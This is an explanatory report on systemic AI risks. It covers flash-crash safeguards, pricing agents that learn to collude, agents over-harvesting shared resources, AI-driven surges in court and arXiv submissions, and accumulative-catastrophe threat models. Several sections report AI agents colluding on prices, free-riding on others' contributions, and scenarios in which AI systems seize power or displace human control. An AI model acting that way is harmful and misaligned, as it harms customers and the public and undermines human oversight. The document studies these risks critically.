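The five-second pause seems to have ended the fall in the E-mini because it gave buyers time to return. Regulators built on that idea. The US already had circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices fall too far, but the lowest threshold was a 10% drop in the Dow, and the crash stopped just short of that.

In June 2010, within two months of the crash, the SEC approved a trial of five-minute trading pauses for any large company's shares if their price moved sharply. But a pause began only after a trade at an extreme price, and a single mistaken trade could set one off. In 2012 the SEC replaced this system with price bands. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, exchanges refuse trades too far above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For many shares the limit is 5% or 10%. If the price stays at the edge of its band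 for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

The SEC also tightened the rules for halting trading across the whole market. It lowered the thresholds from 10%, 20% and 30% to 7%, 13% and 20%, and exchanges now measure them on the broader S&P 500. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 pm stops all trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% stops it for the rest of the day.

This is a fairly good record for institutions. The first repair took weeks and most of the rest was in place within three years, partly because the exchanges had complete records and could intervene at a single point. The repair was imperfect, though. On 24 August 2015, exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, traded far from their usual prices. Pollackov, in *SEC moves amend circuit breaker rules*, blames this partly on mechanisms that were supposed to limit volatility. He managed such funds for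 an investment company, so he had an interest in the rules, but his account illustrates that automatic safeguards also interact with one another.

### What AI agents could add

An AI agent chooses how to reach the goal its user sets, whereas the programs of 2010 followed fixed instructions. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call this "solution autonomy" in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They see three new risks for the financial system: agents converging on the same strategy, dependence on a few cloud and model providers, and failures caused by interactions between agents.

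Firms can end up acting alike without any contact between them. If several of them run agents on similar models trained on overlapping data, the agents may all sell at once. People can also act alike without planning it together, as depositors do when they queue outside a failing bank, so Reed and colleagues go too far when they write that similar behaviour among humans is always intentional. They are more persuasive when they argue that agents could herd faster and more strongly than people do. They apply the same reasoning to agents that moderate online content, which might all make the same mistake about what people are allowed to say.

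Agents also make it harder to learn from accidents. A supervisor usually studies a failure, finds the cause and tells other firms how to avoid it. After the 2010 crash, investigators could read the selling program's rule and see what it had done. Reed and colleagues point out that an agent may act differently in the same situation next time and can't reliably explain what it did, so supervisors learn little from one breach about the next.

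Central bankers share some of these concerns. The Bank of England's 2025 report *Financial Stability in Focus* noted that firms' collective behaviour can threaten stability even when each firm manages its own risks well. In March 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said that the risks from AI would probably increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on agents in payments and markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*). The Bank is now running simulations to see whether agents would herd and deepen a sell-off, according to Reuters's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Bank also rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it had taken a "wait-and-see" approach.

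The Financial Stability Board warned in June 2026 that shared models, shared data and a few dominant suppliers could lead institutions to behave the same way in a downturn, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The Board has since finalised 12 recommended practices for financial institutions. They cover areas such as governance, cybersecurity and supplier management, according to TechInformed's report on the draft, *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). A bank can follow all 12 and still not know that its agent would sell at the same time as other banks' agents.

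These are still warnings, because no market crash on the scale of the one in 2010 has yet been traced to AI agents built on language models. Simulated sell-offs can reveal weaknesses worth fixing, but they can't give the probability of a real crash, because their results depend on the models, instructions and trading limits that the researchers choose.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

In unplanned coordination, unlike in a cascade, nothing breaks. The best-known evidence is a computer experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two simulated firms sold competing products, and each let an algorithm set its price. Each algorithm started with no knowledge of the market, tried different prices, and kept a running estimate of the long-run profit from each, given what both firms had charged in the previous round.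 The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

The algorithms learned to charge more than competing firms would. Their profits typically rose 70% to 90% of the way from the normal competitive level to what a monopolist would earn. The rise was smaller with more competitors, but it was still 64% with three firms and 56% with four. The algorithms also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

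The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. A shop that changed its prices every hour would take 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds, and its costs, customers and rivals would change many times. Firms could train algorithms in a simulation first, but the strategies might not work against rivals' algorithms trained elsewhere.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred which ones had adopted it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and quicker reactions to rivals. Profit margins rose by about 9% at adopting stations with competitors nearby. Those without local competitors saw no such increase, which suggests that the software weakened competition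 rather than just helping managers run their stations better.

The most telling evidence comes from areas with exactly two stations, where margins rose by 28% when both adopted the software but did not rise when only one did. The increase took about a year to appear, as one would expect if the algorithms had to learn. However, Assad and colleagues inferred adoption indirectly and could not see how the software worked, so they could not tell whether it raised prices by punishing price cuts, as in Calvano and colleagues' simulation, or in some other way.

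Language models reach prices above the competitive level much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market for 300 rounds. The instructions told the agents to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion, yet prices soon settled above the competitive level. When the instructions added a reminder that undercutting a rival usually brings in more sales, agents charged less, though still more than competitive firms would. A manager could therefore raise prices across a market with an innocent-looking instruction. However, the simulated market had two sellers and lacked new entrants, customers who complain and a competition authority.

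Diversity has a clearer benefit here than in the bank example. If the German result holds elsewhere, one station that keeps setting its own prices protects customers at both stations.

### Five agents and a lake

Pricing agents harm customers, but agents that share a resource can also ruin themselves. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents based on language models fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and afterwards they can talk to one another. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit.

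If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake is full again the next month. If each takes 12, a fifth too much, only 40 remain, and these grow to 80. A second catch of 60 leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month, the agents empty the lake before everyone has caught 12 tons.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two similar problems, a shared pasture and pollution. Most groups exhausted the resource within the 12 months, and even the best model sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Groups did better when the agents could talk to each other, and when a prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they were about to. The prompt's effect suggests that many agents had not worked out the combined effect of their choices.

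Better reasoning may not solve the problem. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a related task. Each agent decides how much to pay into a common fund and can join a group that punishes those who pay too little. Several models trained to reason at length before answering contributed less than older models without that training. An agent that understands the game better also understands that it can profit from others' contributions.

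The two studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The settings also left out most of what protects real lakes, such as quotas, licences and inspectors who can fine a crew for catching too much.

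## Has ordinary use of AI already overloaded public institutions?

Everyone who uses a court or a benefits office shares its limited working time, and for a long time the effort of writing kept demand down. Anyone can contest a refused benefit or object to a tax valuation, but many people don't, because they would have to learn the rules, find the right form and write a convincing letter. A chatbot removes most of that effort. This can cause flooding, a surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains an institution because AI has made them easy to produce. Flooding affects the bodies that are supposed to correct other harms. So far there is evidence of strain in many places, but not of collapse.

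In the simplest economic model, people make a request when they expect to gain more than it costs them. Suppose an appeal has a 20% chance of recovering €1,000, so it is worth €200 on average. Someone who would need two days to write it, and values that time at €250, doesn't appeal. With a chatbot she can write it in an hour, so she does. Her case is as good as before, and she has done nothing improper.

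Suppose the office receives 1,000 appeals a month and can decide 1,050. If appeals rise by 4%, the office still keeps up. If they rise by 20%, it falls behind by 150 a month, and after a year it has a backlog of 1,800 cases. Each appeal then adds slightly to the wait for others in the queue. A backlog also builds up if there are still 1,000 appeals a month but each takes 20% longer to read, because the staff can then decide only 875. Limiting the number of appeals per person would not help with that.

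### The search for flooded services

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) looked for such surges in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, including benefits, tax and justice. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that AI might have affected, and further AI steps investigated them before the first author checked the results. A service counted as a case only if there was a specific way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and a government body or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. The search found 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions.

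Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. For example, some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long. Most cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith, with exceptions such as Brazilians who used AI-generated medical certificates to claim disability benefits.

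In 87% of the cases, people used AI to write legally sophisticated text cheaply and handled the rest of the process themselves. Requests became more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. The evidence does not yet include agents that find a service, fill in its forms and follow up to get a reply.

This design cannot show that AI caused the surges. Schmitz and colleagues included a case only if somebody had blamed AI, so they have no comparison group of similar services unaffected by AI. Only 25 cases include volume figures, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release. The 84 cases are 3.7% of the candidates, but that share does not measure how common flooding is, because the model had picked the candidates as likely victims.

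Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries to make the same mistake independently. This is reasonable, but the officials are not entirely independent. They follow the same news, and an agency with a backlog may find it easier to blame AI than its own management. The sample probably also misses cases, since officials can often recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter but not in the short fields of an online form.

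### Fast restrictions and slow improvements

Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain so far as moderate. They found overworked staff, requests for bigger budgets and calls to relax legal duties to reply, but past campaigns of mass public comments had caused worse strain. The more severe cases included the German social courts, objections to Dutch property valuations, and civil claims in Britain and South Korea. In these cases, a successful request is worth money or obliges the authority to act, and little except the difficulty of applying had limited the number of requests. Tax offices are similarly exposed.

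Governments responded to the surge in 56% of the cases, usually with small measures:

| Response | Cases | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools to process requests | 21 | Brazil improves detection of fake medical certificates | Laws often restrict automated decisions |
| Make requests harder to submit | 14 | Japan blocks some public comments by internet address | Shuts out people with good claims |
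| Redesign part of the service | 13 | South Korea adds a way to verify case numbers | Bigger reforms can take years |

The fast measures restrict access, while most measures that add capacity are slow. An agency that already takes payments can raise a fee at short notice, but a new computer system needs money, cooperation between departments and often a new law. A government that waits until the surge arrives will therefore probably use fees, caps or compulsory appointments. Whether these deter someone depends on their means as well as the strength of their case. A €100 fee would discourage someone with a 5% chance of winning €1,000, but it would also stop someone with a 50% chance who doesn't have €100.

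Schmitz and colleagues recommend that institutions identify their most exposed services in advance, build digital identity checks into them and establish which restrictions the law allows. Digital identity lets an office enforce a limit per person and make applying easier by filling in details it already holds. Schmitz and colleagues expect restrictions to prevent a breakdown in most cases, but they base this forecast mainly on earlier surges because they did not measure how well the recent responses worked.

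Hiring more staff may only delay overload. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, multiplies the number of submissions by the time each one needs, and compares this load with the time reviewers have. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff postpones overload by 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). Slowing the growth postpones it longer, which is why Naito argues for limits on submissions. But the calculation assumes that the load never stops growing. The number of people with a refused benefit to contest is limited, and if appeals level off at twice their old number, doubling the staff solves the problem permanently.

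### Plaintiffs without lawyers in US federal courts

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on courts. It analyses about 2.8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts between the fiscal years 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs represented themselves in 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and in 16.94% afterwards.

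| Average filings per quarter | Before ChatGPT | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civil cases | 36,697 | 37,765 | +2.9% |
| Plaintiff without a lawyer | 4,152 | 6,423 | +54.7% |
| Plaintiff with a lawyer | 31,654 | 30,637 | −3.2% |

The courts therefore received only slightly more cases, but many more came from people without legal training. Court staff's workload may have grown by more than 2.9%, because they probably need longer to work out what an untrained plaintiff is claiming. Cohen-Sasson concludes that the burden is rising faster than courts can absorb it, but the study did not measure staff time or backlogs.

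The share of plaintiffs who represent themselves had been rising by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. After ChatGPT's release it rose by about 3 points a year, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. The increase looks real and remains after statistical adjustments for the pandemic, the court district and the type of case. But a before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused it, because everyone gained access to ChatGPT at about the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. There was no clear jump at the release date, which is consistent with people taking up the tool gradually, but equally consistent with other gradual changes, such as rising legal fees. The pattern also varied by subject, with the share falling in immigration and social security cases.

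Cohen-Sasson then looked for signs of AI in the text of 12,842 complaints from two categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. The signs were sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT, so only the increase over the earlier rate counts. Among complaints written without a court form, the net share with signs of AI drafting was 13.9%. This share rose along with ChatGPT's user numbers, but any two quantities that rise over the same three years will be correlated.

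The extra self-represented cases make up about 35% of the later total. If the 13.9% applied to all self-represented plaintiffs, and none of the flagged cases would have been filed without AI, AI drafting would explain about two fifths of the increase. The true share could be lower, because some of these people would have sued without AI. It could also be higher, because the method misses people who asked a chatbot for advice or rewrote its text.

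The flagged complaints looked more professional, with 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 in other freely drafted complaints from the same period. Yet among closed cases, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. Many recent cases are still open, so this gap may change. Only 47 flagged cases ended in a clear judgment for either side, too few to learn much from win rates.

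AI may write fluent complaints that leave out the specific facts a judge needs. It may also lead people to file weaker cases, either because filing is easier or because a chatbot agreed that they were wronged. The study cannot separate these explanations.

### Scientific papers and the people who check them

Scientific publishing also relied on the effort of writing to limit submissions, although most of its gatekeepers are not public bodies. Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers on the server arXiv before peer review, and volunteer moderators check that each one is relevant and meets basic scholarly standards. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total took eight years to double, then nearly doubled again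 in two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

Submissions have grown fastest in arXiv's AI section, where they increased more than sixfold in two years, as The Insider reported. Some of that increase must reflect the boom in AI research, not just the use of AI to write papers.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month, which Boboris calls a stopgap. Rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators spend time on them too. A paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it, so a team of five could still submit ten a month. According to The Insider, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. If he is right, a cap suits arXiv well, because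 the problem comes partly from heavy users. A cap would do much less in federal courts, where 79% of the flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in the sample before.

The cap was arXiv's third new barrier within a year. The Decoder reported that arXiv had already stopped accepting most computer science review articles and position papers without proof that a journal or conference had accepted them. Since January 2026, first-time submitters have also needed an endorsement from an established author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). SocArXiv, a similar server for social science, turned away most papers about AI for about three months to relieve its moderators, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). These measures were quick, but they also kept out good work by newcomers and by social scientists who study AI.

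Journals are under similar pressure. Dahl, who runs the submission platform ScholarOne, reports that its journals received 33% more papers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The smallest journals, which have the fewest staff, received 81% more. Between 2022 and 2025, desk rejections, in which an editor turns a paper down without sending it to reviewers, rose by 72%, while total decisions rose by 43%.

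Reviewers use AI to save time too. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, analysed the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. It classified 15,899 of them, or 21%, as entirely AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. The conference had about 19,500 papers and 75,800 reviews (Slashdot, *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*), or about four reviews per paper. If the AI-generated reviews were spread at random, about 61% of papers (1 − 0.79⁴) received at least one. Pangram benefits from alarm about AI text, but it tested its software on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

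An overloaded institution may therefore keep up with its work by doing it less carefully. Naito cites research finding that when US patent examiners had less time for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were of lower average validity. This damage would not show up in backlogs. Schmitz and colleagues, who found moderate strain in public services, may have underestimated it for the same reason.

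### The contest over detection

Institutions could try to detect and reject AI-written submissions. In *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, an essay on the website Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders call this an arms race in which each side keeps adapting the same technology to beat the other. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld closed to new submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-generated. It later reopened and said it could separate human stories from AI-generated ones well enough. Schneier and Sanders doubt that any editor or program can do so indefinitely.

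False alarms also matter at this scale. If humans wrote 80% of arXiv's September submissions, a detector that misclassified 1% of human work as AI-written would wrongly flag about 320 papers in that month. Naito cites a test in which widely used detectors misclassified more than half of a set of essays by non-native English writers.

arXiv requires stronger proof. Authors face a one-year suspension if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they submitted unchecked AI output, CERN Courier (2026) reported, such as references to papers that don't exist. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but warned that it may be impossible to enforce at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). It also catches only careless authors, and better models will probably make fewer such mistakes. A cap on submissions avoids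 the contest because it applies to everyone, however they write.

Schneier and Sanders also think AI help with writing is often good. Rich people have long paid others to polish their job applications and letters to politicians, and well-funded scientists have hired editors. A chatbot offers similar help to everyone else. Schneier and Sanders object to fraud, for example when a lobbyist uses AI to write many letters and passes them off as the views of separate citizens.

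### Was the demand there all along?

On a more favourable reading, much of the new demand comes from people the old system shut out, and the strain reveals a shortage that existed before AI. Some services were affordable only because eligible people didn't apply. Schmitz and colleagues note that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, and that some governments tolerate or deliberately maintain burdens that discourage claims. Demand also rose with easier access before chatbots existed. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

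The court data partly support this reading. First-time plaintiffs were more common among the flagged complaints (79.4%) than among the others (70.2%). Poverty is harder to assess. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, so Cohen-Sasson sees little sign that poor litigants are driving the surge. But the number of self-represented plaintiffs grew so much that the number with waivers must still have risen, by roughly 31% based on quarterly averages. Poorer people may also have gained access to the courts, though more slowly than others.

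If the old barriers mainly kept out people with good claims, the new requests should succeed about as often as the old ones. Courts dismiss seven or eight more complaints per 100 when they are flagged than when they come from other self-represented plaintiffs, which is a modest difference. That gap may exaggerate the difference in merit, because someone who doesn't know the procedure can lose a good case.

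At journals, by contrast, most of the additional papers were probably weaker than the earlier ones, unless editors were turning away good work because they lacked space or reviewers. ScholarOne's editors issued 1.69 desk rejections for every paper they accepted in 2022, and 2.49 in 2025. Given the 72% rise in desk rejections, this implies that acceptances grew by only about 17%, with about seven extra desk rejections for each extra acceptance. Dahl thinks AI has exposed an existing problem, since reviewers were already tired and declining more requests before the surge.

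The two readings call for different remedies. A fee that brought the imaginary benefits office back to 1,000 appeals a month would stop its backlog from growing under either reading. But if the people who used to give up had good claims, they would again go without a hearing.

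## Could many small harms add up to a catastrophe?

An overloaded court can cause real injustice, but much less harm than a catastrophe. The weakest step in the argument is the one from harms like this to catastrophe, because most accumulated harms level off. A backlog, for example, grows only until the government hires more clerks or people stop applying.

Slow harms lead to an accumulative catastrophe only if four conditions hold together. The harms have to reinforce one another, each making others more likely or more severe. The usual corrections, such as new laws, protests or changes in what people buy, have to fail or come too late. The damage has to be hard to undo. It also has to reach the institutions that would otherwise repair it, which is why flooded courts and agencies matter even if their backlogs are still moderate.

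### When damage outruns repair

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much the outcome depends on the health of institutions. Suppose that each year AI adds 11 points of damage to a society and institutions repair 40% of the existing damage. Damage then settles at 27.5 points, where yearly repair (0.4 × 27.5) equals yearly harm. More yearly harm would raise that level, but damage would still stop growing.

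Now suppose the institutions lose 1% of their ability to repair for every point of damage, *D*. Yearly repair becomes 0.4*D*(1 − *D*/100), which peaks at 10 points when *D* is 50. Damage still levels off if AI adds 8 points a year, but it keeps growing if AI adds 11, because that is more than the institutions can ever repair in a year.

| Damage after | 8 points of harm a year | 11 points of harm a year |
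|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 25 | 40 |
| 20 years | 27 | 51 |
| 30 years | 28 | 63 |
| 40 years | 28 | Over 100, beyond repair |

At 11 points a year, damage grows so slowly in the second and third decades that the society might look almost stable before it collapses in the fourth.

A shock can also start a collapse. At 8 points of harm a year, damage settles at about 28, and the society recovers from any shock that leaves damage below 72. At 9.9 points a year, damage settles at 45 and the threshold for recovery falls to 55, so a shock of just over 10 points is enough to cause a collapse.

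Real societies don't have a single stock of damage, and unlike in the model, their governments can build new capacity during a crisis. Anyone who predicts an accumulative catastrophe therefore has to show that AI weakens institutions faster than people can strengthen them.

### Four accounts of a slow catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) introduced the distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. Both concern existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. Most earlier writers had imagined a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, and the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The trigger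 can be modest, because failures in one weakened system spread to others.

Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, and surveillance has eroded trust. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. She presents this as a thought experiment, not a forecast. Several of its elements, including bioterrorism and cybercrime, are plainly misuse, so the scenario is a better illustration of how harms might accumulate than of how well-intentioned people might cause all of them.

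*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, describes a path to catastrophe in which no system has to break down. Economies, states and cultures have always needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people leverage, because they can strike, shop elsewhere, vote or refuse to cooperate. If AI systems take over these roles, people lose that leverage and institutions can gradually stop serving them. Each replacement may make sense on its own, because the AI system is cheaper or better at the job. The paper argues that existing trends and incentives could produce this result without any hostile AI or single breakthrough.

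Critch and Russell's *TASRA* covers a wider range of disasters, including sudden ones. It sorts them by who acted and what they intended:

| Type of risk | Who acted, and with what intent |
|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many creators or users, none of them primarily accountable |
| Bigger than expected | Creators who did not expect a large effect on society |
| Worse than expected | Creators who expected a large effect, but a good one |
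| Wilful indifference | Creators who accepted harm as a side effect of profit or influence |
| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals who meant to do harm |
| State weaponisation | States that used AI as a weapon |

In "The production web", one of their stories about diffusion of responsibility, competing companies sell software that helps managers run a business. It works so well that managers hand over most of their jobs to it, and the most automated firms outcompete the rest. These firms increasingly trade with one another, in ways too fast and complicated for boards or regulators to follow. Eventually they use up things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. The story begins like ordinary business competition, but its ending rests on the large assumption that every government would fail to stop the firms while its own population ran out of water.

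The fourth account concerns a polycrisis, a set of crises that make one another worse. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, divides this account into three claims: that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, that these harms will interact to make the total much worse than the sum of the parts, and that the result will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales argues only that each claim is plausible enough to deserve further work.

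His main mechanism is the one in the model above, in which harm reduces a society's ability to respond to further harm. He describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Dealing with AI-enabled attacks uses up staff and money, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can shield themselves from the effects, so those with the most power have the least reason to act.
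- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

Bales then describes three ways a polycrisis could become an existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or states might gain lasting control. AI systems might come to make most important decisions and pursue measurable targets, such as economic output, at the expense of human wellbeing. Or AI systems might seize power from a society too weak to resist.

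He considers only interactions that make matters worse. In a footnote he accepts that some could help, for example if a dramatic accident led to careful regulation that also prevented other harms. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are a small example of an accident prompting restraint. An estimate of the actual risk would have to include helpful interactions too.

The four accounts disagree most about how the damage becomes permanent:

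| Account | What builds up | Why people can't reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | Weakness in connected social systems | A trigger makes them fail together |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Reliance on AI instead of people | People have lost their leverage |
| *TASRA*, the production web | Output of automated firms | The firms have destroyed what people need to live |
| Bales | Harms that weaken society's response | A few people or AI systems hold the power |

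These differences affect what to watch for. Power cuts and bank failures might be early signs of the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, but gradual disempowerment could happen in a country where everything worked and incomes were rising.

### From lost jobs to lost power

A flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows one route to a gradual loss of control. AI becomes more capable, organisations use it widely, people lose their paid work, and they can no longer afford to live. Adding the political part of *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a longer chain, in which the evidence runs out about halfway:

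| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI can do tasks that people are paid for | Strong |
| Firms adopt it | Strong, though only about 22% of US firms used AI in 2026 |
| Many workers lose jobs or pay | Limited so far |
| New work does not replace what they lost | Disputed |
| Governments do not make up the lost income | Conjecture |
| Citizens lose political influence | Conjecture, with partial analogies |
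| They can never regain it | Conjecture |

Job losses would have to be large and lasting to add up to a catastrophe. So far there have been too few to test Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model. Bales describes two effects that could offset the losses. AI may raise productivity and so increase demand for the tasks people still do, and it may create new kinds of work, as computers created IT support. Even then, wages could fall for a time while workers learned new skills.

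The step from unemployment to destitution is less obvious than the flowchart makes it look. If machines replaced most workers because they were more productive, the economy should be able to produce at least as much as before. People would go hungry only if the owners of the machines kept the gains and governments let them, and voters would have strong reason to object. The pathway therefore depends more on assumptions about politics than on assumptions about jobs.

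Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government has less reason to listen to its citizens if it gets its revenue from automated companies and its security from automated forces. Oil states are a partial analogy, since many governments that rely on oil revenue instead of taxes are autocracies. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. Established institutions can evidently survive when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes, although Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers.

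There is no direct evidence on whether people could regain lost influence, because no society has lost it in this way. Dictatorships have often fallen when soldiers and officials refused orders. Machines that did the same work might never refuse, so people could lose this way of regaining influence. This is reasonable speculation about technology that doesn't yet exist on the necessary scale.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

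When researchers can't measure a risk, they often ask experts to estimate it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, Alexander Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 specialists in 37 countries about 24 risks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and participants saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three. Participants assessed only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts assessed each risk.

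For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur within five years. The "catastrophic" level included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this for two scenarios. In one, governments and organisations continue as they are, and in the other they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

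| Average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, including governance failure, at about 14%. With mitigation, the average stayed above 10% for five risks: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

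These figures sound more alarming than they should, because $100 billion is a low threshold for a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion of damage in 2005, and the United States recovered. The scale puts a loss of that size at the same level as permanent worldwide dictatorship, so the 20% probability of "catastrophic" harm includes outcomes far less severe than the collapse of civilisation.

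The averages also hide sharp disagreement about the worst outcomes. If eight of ten experts gave a catastrophe a 2% chance and the other two gave it 60%, the average would be 13.6%, a figure none of them gave.

Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that their panel may worry more than other experts do, because it consists of people who work on AI risk, some of whom volunteered. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Part of that gap comes from definitions, because one tournament set the threshold at about 800 million deaths instead of one million.

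Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel for a combined probability, and readers also can't simply calculate one from the 24 estimates, because the paper warns that the outcomes are probably correlated. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If every catastrophe happened in the same circumstances, the combined chance could be as low as that of the likeliest one, 21.5%. A reader who thinks even 21.5% is too high for five years has to reject some of the panel's estimates.

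The study provides little evidence for or against slow accumulation. Its questions covered each risk separately, although risks such as disinformation and distrust of institutions reinforce each other, and five years is short for a gradual process. Saeri and colleagues add that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster than a slow social change. The study is more useful as a ranking of worries and as evidence that specialists expect ordinary precautions to help.

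### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens harm but none that slows it. In both, he argues, society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. The history of resistance to new technology suggests otherwise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, activists have held hunger strikes, and others have tried to corrupt AI training data. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were.

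Jedlička's criticism is not entirely fair to Kasirzadeh, who does describe citizens resisting surveillance. In her account, governments respond with more surveillance, so resistance adds to the problem. By Jedlička's own reading, Kulveit and colleagues also consider a revolt but expect AI-assisted security forces to contain it. Neither these papers nor Jedlička's examples settle whether resistance would succeed. Workers noticed the harm from machines and broke them, but the machines stayed, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effect was often short-lived.

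His stronger argument is that a permanent loss of human control would have to happen almost everywhere, while the United States, China and the European Union have different laws and institutions and are already adopting AI at different speeds. If one of them went badly wrong, the others could learn from it.

The usual reply, which Bales makes, is that competition would force cautious groups to hand decisions to AI, because they would otherwise lose to groups that do. This is plausible for armies and exporting firms, but much less so for courts, schools and pensions, where a country can keep people in charge if it is willing to pay for them.

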